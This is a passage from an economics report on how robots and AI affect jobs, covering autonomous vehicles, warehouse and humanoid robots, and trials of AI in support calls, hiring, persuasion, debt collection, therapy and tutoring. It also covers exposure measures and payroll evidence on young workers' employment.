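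The remaining work can also move abroad. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that some of the company's agents are in the Philippines. Workers abroad can advise an American taxi over the internet, though they could never compete to drive one. Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies about their remote staff, objects to the use of overseas agents on grounds of safety, security and privacy. In a report, his office calls for much stricter standards for cars without a safety driver. Such rules could increase the number of agents or bring their jobs back to the United States.

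### Driverless trucks

Self-driving trucks are at an earlier stage. Axios described them in March 2026 as beginning to roll out across America, typically with remote overseers. Aurora started hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, though the software still did the driving.

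An observer in the cab costs about as much as a driver, so a truck with an observer saves labour only if that person can rest while it moves or accepts lower pay. The expertise model predicted this ride-along job, which came about because a manufacturer was cautious, not because anyone needed help with the freight. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, doubt that laws requiring attendants in driverless vehicles would give taxi operators a long-run career, since the attendants would only watch.

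Waymo's safety record is weak evidence of how safe driverless trucks would be. Its comparison covers passenger cars on surface streets, while long-haul trucks spend most of their time on freeways, which Waymo has had to withdraw from. Freeways are usually simpler because they have no pedestrians or junctions, but a vehicle approaching a closed lane at full speed has less time to ask a remote agent for help. A truck needs to handle closures reliably before its owner can take the driver out, even if closures are a tiny part of the trip.

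### Picking, stowing and unloading

Vulcan, a robot Amazon introduced in May 2025, puts goods into fabric shelves and takes them out. Sensors in its gripper measure force, so it can push items aside to make room. Amazon said at the time that Vulcan could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of items it stocks. The robot works mainly on the highest and lowest shelves, which people reach by climbing a ladder or crouching. Workers fill and empty the middle shelves, and take over when Vulcan can't move an item.

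Amazon's Vulcan robot doesn't have to find its way around a building, because successors of the Kiva robots bring the shelves to it. Amazon had spent more than a decade arranging its warehouses for those mobile robots before it added Vulcan to do one of the remaining tasks. A small warehouse with fixed shelves would have to pay for the rearrangement as well as the new robot.

Boston Dynamics' Stretch requires much less change to the building. The robot, an arm with a suction gripper on a wheeled base, drives into a trailer or shipping container and moves the boxes onto a conveyor. Most trailers are alike and most boxes have flat sides, so the surroundings are already structured without being rebuilt for the robot. People still handle the goods after they leave the conveyor. In May 2025 the logistics company DHL signed a memorandum to deploy 1,000 more of the robots, which is stronger evidence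 of commercial use than a pilot but weaker than robots already at work.

*Estimating the Task Content of Work* (Bouquet, Bagnoli and Sheffi, 2025) estimates how much American labour such tasks take up. It covers about 2.2 million people who move and manage goods inside warehouses and similar buildings. It converts O*NET data on how often workers do each task into shares of their time, then multiplies those shares by the number of workers. The result is in full-time equivalents, each equal to the hours of one full-time worker.

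Moving materials takes the most labour, between 200,000 and 340,000 full-time equivalents. Automating 60 percent of it would replace at least 120,000 of these, and automating a tenth would replace 20,000 to 34,000. The ten largest activities, which include moving materials, loading, sorting and packing, account for 54 percent of all the work.

Bouquet and colleagues also score each activity's exposure to AI by how closely its description matches news articles about automation. They give more weight to neutral articles because those are more likely to describe real deployments. The most exposed activities account for about 367,000 full-time equivalents, or 16.4 percent of the workforce. A third of that is marking goods for identification, and the rest is mostly checking, recording and reading work orders.

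The high scores went to warehouse paperwork, while Vulcan and Stretch do the lifting and reaching, so the news-based score is a weak guide to which tasks robots will take. The labour estimates are also rough, because Bouquet and colleagues assume that every task in an occupation takes equally long whenever it is done. Sticking a label on a box takes seconds and loading a trailer can take an hour, so the method probably overstates the labour spent on marking and understates that spent on heavy work.

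Warehouses hired many more people as robots spread. The number of these workers with only a high-school diploma rose from 1.34 million in 2015 to 2.01 million in 2024, although part of the rise comes from a 2019 change in occupation codes. Employment has been flat since about 2021. Online shopping probably raised demand for packing faster than machines reduced the labour per parcel, as in the cleaning example of elastic demand. The plateau may mean that these two effects now roughly cancel out.

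### Humanoids: orders, pilots and paid work

Announcements about humanoid robots mix planned production capacity and orders with actual commercial use. Tesla plans a production line with capacity for a million humanoids a year. China's UBTech reported more than a billion yuan of orders for its Walker robots in 2025, but some of the buyers were centres that collect training data, where the robots practise tasks that bring in no revenue.

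BMW ran one of the best-documented pilots of humanoid robots at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure, which makes the robots, reported in November 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 operating hours, or roughly 72 parts an hour. The parts were identical and always went to the same place. A conventional factory arm can also do such work, so the pilot is better evidence that humanoid robots can last through shifts than that they can do anything new.

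Paid work by humanoid robots was rarer. In June 2024 the logistics company GXO agreed to pay a subscription for Digit, a robot from Agility Robotics, to carry plastic totes at a clothing warehouse in Georgia. By November 2025 Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes, or fewer than 300 per weekday, which one person could probably carry in a couple of hours. By the end of 2025, a customer had been willing to pay for humanoids, but they had yet to replace much labour.

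### What factory robots did to workers

The best evidence of effects on employment and pay comes from the older, programmed robots that weld and paint in factories. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compares American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, estimating each area's exposure from its mix of industries and the robots those industries installed. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers over that period, so the national effect was modest.

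Graetz and Michaels found more favourable effects in *Robots at Work* (2018), which compares industries across 17 rich countries from 1993 to 2007. Robots raised annual labour productivity growth by about 0.36 percentage points, lowered prices and had no significant effect on total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of employment fell.

The two results can both be right, because they measure different things. Graetz and Michaels ask whether an industry that installs more robots cuts its hours compared with other industries, and cheaper output can raise sales enough to prevent that. Acemoglu and Restrepo also capture losses outside the factory, such as at shops where its workers used to spend their wages. Petrova and colleagues summarise research that fits this reading, in which firms that adopt robots tend to grow and employ more people overall, partly at the expense of competitors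 and of their own production workers. A study of one successful factory can therefore find job growth even when the region as a whole is losing jobs.

Petrova and colleagues measured how robots affect workers' chances of moving into better jobs, which figures for jobs and wages miss. Using more than 18 million résumés from 2000 to 2017, they calculated a "career value" for each occupation and place, meaning expected lifetime earnings, including the chance of moving to better-paid work. One more robot per thousand workers lowered career value by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Two-thirds of the loss came from lower wages and one-third from fewer moves into better jobs. Workers with 6 to 20 years' experience lost the most, and a college degree gave little protection.

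Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, they use robot adoption in Europe to separate the technology's effect from local American conditions. A shock that hit the same industries on both continents, such as Chinese competition, could still distort the estimate. They also measure an area's exposure by its industries, but robots are concentrated in fewer places than that measure implies.

### Why learning robots may differ

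Workers who lost factory jobs to programmed robots could look for work in warehouses, delivery vans or hotels, usually at lower pay. Robots that learn are designed for those same jobs. If employers cut packing, driving and cleaning jobs at about the same time, displaced workers will have fewer other jobs to move into, and wages could fall by more than the 0.42 percent that Acemoglu and Restrepo found.

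The speed of adoption could also differ. Engineers had to design each factory cell, so robots spread slowly and mainly through large plants. Waymo can improve the driving software in thousands of cars overnight, but it still has to buy the cars and get permission to operate in each area. Its fleet grew from 3,000 cars in February to 4,488 in November 2026, which is faster than heavy equipment usually spreads but slower than software does.

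However, much semi-routine work serves local customers. A car factory with robots could take sales from a plant in another state, and the losses showed up there. A hotel can't clean rooms in another city, so cheaper cleaning is more likely to lower room rates or make cleaning more frequent than to close distant hotels. Workers may also share tasks with a machine for years, as they do with Vulcan, because the machine handles only some of the items.

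The loss of career steps may carry over most directly. Petrova and colleagues studied industrial robots only up to 2016, before tools such as ChatGPT appeared, but they warn that AI may affect people whose own jobs survive. Some packers become shift supervisors, and some drivers become dispatchers. If machines take most of the entry-level jobs, fewer people will reach these better-paid jobs from the warehouse floor or the cab, even if employers still need as many supervisors and dispatchers.

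## Trials of AI in interpersonal work

Supervisors and dispatchers spend much of their day dealing with people, which economists long considered the kind of work safest from automation. The best-known evidence for this view is economist David Deming's 2017 paper, *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that require a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce, while math-heavy jobs with little social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Deming also found that social skills predicted pay and full-time employment much better for Americans who started work in the mid-2000s than for those who started in the mid-1980s.

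Deming's explanation rests on Polanyi's paradox, since reading another person takes tacit knowledge. But he measured what employers paid for social skill, not what machines could do, and he wrote only that social interaction had "so far" proven difficult to automate. His figures end a decade before ChatGPT. His model also defines social skill as the ability to divide tasks among colleagues without much friction, which describes a manager better than a support agent, whose work consists of conversation. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, found that the rising reward went largely to people with college degrees, which most care workers lack.

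How far a machine can replace a person depends on what the work produces and what it requires. Some conversations have a result the employer can measure, such as a solved problem, a suitable recruit or a repaid loan. Therapy and teaching depend on trust that builds over months, and nursing and home care involve physical work as well as conversation.

### Support calls

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large company that sells business software. The company gave agents an AI assistant at different times, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, read the customer's chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

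Customer-service agents who used the AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour. The increase was about 30 percent among less skilled and less experienced agents, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. When an outage cut off the suggestions, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before they got it, so some of the gain came from learning. Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often.

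In Autor and Thompson's expertise model, a tool like this supplies the hard part of the job, so more people can do it and pay should fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not test this because they had no data on wages or on how many people the firm wanted to hire. They did find that the best agents followed the software's suggestions more and more, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If the best agents contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions will have less to learn from. A field experiment at Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also produced evidence that AI help can disrupt the work of top performers.

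In all of these cases, AI assisted people in their work. The evidence on replacing agents comes mostly from companies, some of which have backtracked. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, which it equated with the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. That August, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, and admitted it had misjudged whether it still needed those jobs.

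Both companies seem to have judged the software by how many conversations it handled rather than how many problems it solved. Their software was also one or two generations behind what a call centre can buy now, so the two reversals are better evidence of how firms judge the work than of the technology's eventual limits.

### Job interviews

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested an AI that conducted entire job interviews alone. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits entry-level customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications that went directly to a person or to the AI, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring. The voice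 agent disclosed at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the recruiters and, like them, could adapt its follow-up questions. A human recruiter then reviewed every interview, along with a language and reasoning test, and decided whether to make an offer.

At PSG, 9.73 percent of applicants interviewed by AI received an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those interviewed by people, although recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. The applicants it interviewed were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to be there a month later. Transcripts show that the AI covered more of the required topics and drew out more of the information that recruiters use to decide, which may explain these results.

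Recruiters scored the AI's interviews higher, mostly by giving medium marks where they would otherwise have given low ones. They might have been more lenient with interviews they had not conducted, but leniency alone should have let in weaker recruits. Instead, among applicants who accepted an offer, those from AI interviews were 6 percent more likely to start and 6 percent more likely to last a month. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive, though according to the hiring review, this result is narrower than the rest.

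The experiment automated interviewing, the part of recruiting that is easiest to learn. Judging candidates is harder to learn because the results come so late, and PSG left that to people. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own. If an interview takes 20 minutes and a review five, the AI cuts a recruiter's time per applicant from 25 minutes to 10, so the firm needs 60 percent less recruiter time unless it interviews more people.

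About 7 percent of the AI interviews had technical faults, and 5 percent of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to a machine. Refusal can be far more common. In another hiring experiment, *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview completed it. Losing that many hardly matters to an employer with a thousand applicants for ten posts, but it would be a serious problem for a care agency that struggles to fill its rota. After the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG. PSG had no say in the analysis.

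### Changing minds and collecting debts

Selling, fundraising and campaigning depend on persuasion, and AI now persuades better than experts in text chats. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to, and measured every effect against a chat about a non-political topic.

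| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to research them and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past chats. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average.

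The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the conditions, the number of checkable claims in a chat was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. The AI's advantage may therefore be much smaller on the telephone, where listeners can't take in words that quickly.

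In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI or the canvassers gave no more than the control group. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human effect was too small to detect by then. On this evidence, a charity that wants immediate donations might replace its canvassers with AI, but one that depends on monthly donors needs a trial that goes beyond a single conversation.

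Debt collection gave the opposite result. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that uses both people and AI to phone borrowers who have missed a payment. Each month the lender took a random tenth of its newly overdue larger debts and split them in two. AI called one half for the first five days, people called the other half, and from the sixth day people called everyone. By the fifth day the AI had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than people had. Once people took over, they made up most of the gap within days, but 0.8 points remained after a month and barely shrank over the rest of the year. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments.

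On the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI than with a human caller, and those who promised the AI were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. The lender's software dates from around 2021, so part of the gap must come from clumsy conversation, which newer voice models would fix. It is less clear that better speech would make a debtor feel ashamed. A late payer also has to part with money already meant for something else, which is harder than giving away a penny of an unexpected bonus.

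After one upgrade, the lender's AI collected 3 percentage points more in the first five days. The human callers who took over on day six collected 3 points less, because the easier borrowers had already paid, so the total hardly changed. A manager who judged the callers by their collections would have thought they were getting worse.

### Therapy and tutoring

Therabot is a smartphone chatbot from Dartmouth College based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder through online advertisements. Half used the chatbot for eight weeks, with daily prompts for the first four, and half went on a waiting list. Users' depressive symptoms fell by an average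 of 51 percent and their anxiety by 31 percent, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Both fell more than they did in the waiting-list group. Users spent about six hours with the chatbot and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built therapy app with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment among 147 adults over three weeks. ChatGPT is a harder comparison than a waiting list, because people on a waiting list get no attention and have no reason to expect to feel better. Both chatbots reduced depression on one of two scales, and the therapy app did no better than ChatGPT on any measure. Only 39 percent of the app's users finished all nine sessions, compared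 with 62 percent of ChatGPT users.

Good technique does not guarantee better results for patients either. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) report in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* that AI agents from the company Limbic scored higher than licensed therapists on a standard scale of therapeutic skill. Yet in a six-week trial of Limbic's care app, which the company describes in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, patients using the app did about as well as those using digital workbooks.

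Two trials compared AI with human therapists. In one, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. The chatbot group's anxiety score ended 2.17 points lower than the therapy group's and 2.15 points lower than the waiting list's on a 21-point scale. On anxiety, the chatbot therefore outperformed a therapy that did no better than waiting. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the groups.

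Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, separated the effect of who wrote the feedback from the effect of who patients believed wrote it. For nine weeks, 263 adults with social anxiety worked through an online course, and most of them received written feedback on their exercises. An AI wrote it for some and a therapist for others, and the researchers told half of each group the truth about who wrote it and the other half the opposite. Beforehand, patients had rated human feedback as more credible. Neither who wrote the feedback nor who patients were told wrote it made a detectable difference to their symptoms. However, the trial fell short of its planned 480 participants, and its margin of error was too wide to rule out a meaningful disadvantage for the AI.

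A licensed psychologist read every AI message in that trial before it went out and never changed one. Staff intervened more in the Therabot trial, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and correcting 13 inappropriate replies. That is one intervention for roughly every 22 hours of use, so a service like this could need far fewer staff per patient than ordinary therapy, where a therapist is present for every hour, though someone would still have to notice when a person is needed. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. The Israeli chatbot also had a human team on call day and night, according to EurekAlert!, a service for research news.

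These trials are too small to show how often a chatbot fails badly. Therabot's 106 users add up to about 850 patient-weeks. If a chatbot mishandled a crisis once in every 2,000 patient-weeks, a trial of that size would have about a two-in-three chance of missing it, but there would be about five such failures a week in a service with 10,000 patients. Trials also tend to leave out the patients most likely to have a crisis. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* points out that most trials cover mild to moderate depression and anxiety, and Hlynsson and colleagues excluded people with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide. A working therapist has to treat such patients or recognise that they need someone else.

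Trials of AI tutors have found a similar gap between practice and lasting results. At Harvard, the physicist Greg Kestin and colleagues gave 194 students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and one in a well-run interactive class. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time, but the experiment covered only two lessons. In a Turkish high school, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand pupils in four maths sessions. Pupils with an ordinary chat window solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than classmates without AI, but scored 17 percent lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm but did not raise exam marks.

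Both experiments took place before 2025 and used models much weaker than today's. In both, a school had already got the pupils to sit down and work. Getting a reluctant fourteen-year-old to start is a large part of a teacher's job, and an AI tutor cannot easily do it because the pupil has to open the tutor first. The therapy app has the same problem, and 61 percent of its users did not finish it.

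### Care that needs hands

Machines can already hold many of the conversations in nursing and home care. A chatbot can ask how a patient slept, explain a medicine or listen to a lonely client at night, and much of the evidence from therapy applies. But an aide often talks while doing physical work, such as washing a client, so a machine that took over the conversation would not shorten the visit. The aide also needs the conversation to do the physical work well, because the client says when a shoulder hurts or the water is too hot. Software saves time only on conversations separate from physical work, such as a reminder to take a pill or a check-in call between visits.

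Learning robots in recent tests still cannot manage the reverse arrangement, in which the robot lifts while a person talks. Most trials of care robots have studied them as companions. Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested Paro, a therapeutic toy seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian nursing homes over ten weeks. Some residents had the working robot, some had the same seal with its electronics switched off, and some had their usual care. The working seal improved mood and reduced agitation compared with usual care, but its only advantage over the switched-off seal was that residents looked at it and talked to it more. The switched-off seal provided most of the benefit, so a trial that compares a robot only with no robot can overstate what its software adds.

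Japanese nursing homes have bought robots, including aids for moving residents and sensors that monitor them at night. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found in a 2021 study that homes with robots employed more nurses and care workers, mostly on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay was lower, perhaps because they worked fewer demanding shifts. The lifting aids still need a worker present, so the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if a robot could lift residents alone.

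### Would people pay for a person?

If machines become as good as people at this work, some jobs might survive because customers prefer a human. The trials only partly support this. When PSG let job applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer, 78 percent picked the AI. Applicants found the AI less natural but rated the firm equally highly, and those it interviewed were about half as likely to report gender discrimination (3.3 percent compared with 6 percent). The applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that offering the choice helped firms and highly skilled applicants but hurt less experienced ones, so applicants don't always benefit from choosing the AI.

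Telling people that they are dealing with an AI reduces its effectiveness more in some settings than in others. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient salespeople did, but disclosing at the start of the call that the caller was an AI cut its success by 80 percent. People have since become used to talking to machines. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling political messages as AI-written has not been found to make them less persuasive. The Swedish patients expected less from an AI but improved anyway. Prejudice against a machine may fade once people have used it, except where it matters that the other party is human, as it may when a debtor promises to pay.

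None of these studies charged people more for a human, so they measured preference and not what people would pay. A customer who likes both will choose the person only if

value of the person − value of the machine > price of the person − price of the machine.

Suppose an hour with a therapist costs $100 and an hour with a chatbot costs $2. A patient who would pay $50 extra for a human still picks the chatbot, because the human costs $98 extra. As the chatbot's price falls towards zero, the extra amount a customer must be willing to pay for a human approaches the human's full fee. Well-off customers will pay it more often, which could leave a smaller, better-paid group of therapists and tutors serving them.

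The person who receives a service often does not choose who or what provides it. A company decides who answers its support line, and callers can object only by taking their business elsewhere, which is difficult for a bank's mortgage customers and impossible for someone claiming a public benefit. A public agency may decide whether an elderly client's evening call comes from an aide or from software. In these jobs, recipients' preference for a human protects workers only if the buyer shares it.

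Legislators can also impose a preference for human workers. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, but let licensed professionals use it for administrative work. The European Union's 2018 data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid serious decisions that a machine alone makes about them, such as the rejection of a job application. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, so a European lender could not protect its sales by hiding that a caller is an AI.

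Rules that only require a person to be involved do not limit how many cases that person handles. PSG's recruiters and the Swedish psychologist would satisfy most such rules, and each could oversee far more cases than before. The Swedish researchers put a therapist's normal feedback at about 20 minutes per patient a week. If checking an AI's draft takes two minutes, one psychologist can legally serve ten times as many patients. Minimum staffing ratios protect jobs more directly. Since the mid-2000s, California has required at least one nurse for every five patients on general hospital wards, so a hospital there must still employ that many nurses even if software does half of their work.

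## AI use, employment and pay in exposed occupations

A call centre may own software that could answer most of its calls and still keep its agents, because customers' records are confidential or nobody has connected the software to the billing system. Ratings and trials don't show how often this happens. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers have been able to check the ratings against records of what people use AI for, and to examine whether employers in the exposed occupations hire fewer people or pay them less.

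### Matching chat logs to tasks

In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory introduced a measure called observed exposure. It is meant to show how many of the tasks that language models could speed up are already done with them at work, particularly where the AI does the task alone.

Massenkoff and McCrory start with logs of Claude conversations, which software has sorted by the O*NET task each one most resembles. A task counts as covered if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible for a language model and enough work-related conversations match it. It gets full weight if the AI does it with little human involvement, and half weight if a person and the AI work on it together. An occupation's coverage is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

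Take an invented support agent who spends half the day on routine questions, a fifth on writing up calls and the rest on disputes. If companies' software already sends the routine questions to Claude, agents use Claude to help with the write-ups, and the disputes never appear in the logs, the agent's observed exposure is

0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.60.

Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covers only 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers have 67 percent coverage. About 30 percent of American workers, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers, have no coverage at all.

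Some of the gap between 94 and 33 percent comes from obstacles outside the model, such as legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully feasible, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. The gap also depends on how they measure use. Their logs cover one company's products, so a task that people do with ChatGPT can appear not to be done with AI at all. But a task counts as covered once enough conversations match it, even if most people in the occupation do it without AI.

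Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2026) built a similar measure in *Working with AI*, using 200,000 anonymised conversations with the company's chatbot, Bing Copilot. They scored each kind of work activity on how often people asked the AI for it and how successfully the AI handled it. Writing, programming, sales and customer service occupations score high, much as they do in Anthropic's data.

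Both measures are limited because the logs rarely reveal the user's job. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that software classifying the chats therefore tends to assign them to generic tasks. It classified more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. A lawyer editing a contract and a nurse editing a report may both be counted as editors. When Bick and colleagues compared usage data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with their own survey, no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4.

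### Asking the workers

In four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues asked Americans aged 18 to 64 for their occupation, showed them its ten most important O*NET tasks, and had them mark the ones they do and the ones they regularly use generative AI for. By May, 45 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs. Rates were highest in computing, at up to 87 percent, compared with 11 to 14 percent among cleaners and 15 percent among people who stock shelves and fill orders.

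The survey can also be used to test the exposure ratings. Felten's scores explain 53 percent of the variation in use between occupations, Eloundou's β explains 40 percent and Webb's patent scores explain 23 percent. The 2018 machine-learning index, built before chatbots were common, explains less than 1 percent. The scores predict individual workers' use much less well. Even a worker's exact occupation explains less than 18 percent of the variation in whether that person uses AI, and the best exposure scores explain about half of that. Some people use AI for almost everything they do while others in the same job never use it, so a study that treats a whole occupation as "exposed" combines the two groups.

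The largest misses are revealing. Bick and colleagues used another of Eloundou's scores to predict how many workers in each occupation would use AI.

| Occupation | Predicted use | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
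| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Clerical workers use AI much less than the ratings imply. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers follow fixed procedures, handle confidential records and have little reason to experiment, while executives and teachers can choose how they work. The figure for construction equipment operators may be partly due to chance. The results include any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and a sample of 20 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

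Customer service ranks second in Anthropic's measure, yet fewer than a third of its workers report using AI. This can happen because a chatbot that a company puts in front of its support line adds traffic to Anthropic's logs, but the agents have no AI use of their own to report. Surveys of workers are good at finding augmentation but poor at finding automation, because no worker is using the AI when it does the whole task.

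### The 19 percent gap

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. It sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou's β and tracks employment in each group by age.

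One study found no widespread displacement of workers. Total employment in the firms it covered rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4 percent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment since 2022 has fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 this shortfall was 15 percent. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew about 10 percent.

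Firms adjusted by hiring fewer young people. Young workers left their jobs less often in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and departures fell at least as much in the most exposed, so layoffs can't explain the gap. Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar pattern in a government survey. Each month, about 2 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 start a job in an unexposed occupation. That rate has held steady, while the rate for the most exposed occupations has fallen about 14 percent from its 2022 level, a drop that is only just statistically significant.

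Anthropic's logs separate conversations in which people hand a task to the AI from those in which they work through it with the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation of the first kind of use, but had no clear relation to the second.

### Comparing two groups over time

Employment in an occupation can rise or fall for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison reveals little about AI's effect. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found that employment and pay grew between 2019 and 2024 in occupations that score high on Microsoft's measure. This rules out a collapse, but both might have grown faster without AI.

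The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a group that AI has barely touched from the change in the exposed group. For young workers in the payroll data, that is −11 minus 10, or −21 percentage points. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession, cancels out, and so do permanent differences between them. The result is the effect of AI only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it, which nobody can observe.

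Young workers' employment in the most and least exposed occupations did not move in parallel before ChatGPT. The most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic because people could do the work from home. By the middle of 2020, young workers' employment in them had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points, so 13 points of the decline only undo the boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put more weight on the other 17, because a market that was only returning to normal should have stopped falling when it reached its old level in late 2022.

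Interest rates are another possible cause, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms also hired too heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then cut back, which may have contributed. Remote work could matter too if managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet. The table shows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, after the researchers adjusted for some of these causes. The sample consists of firms that ADP has covered since 2018.

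| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

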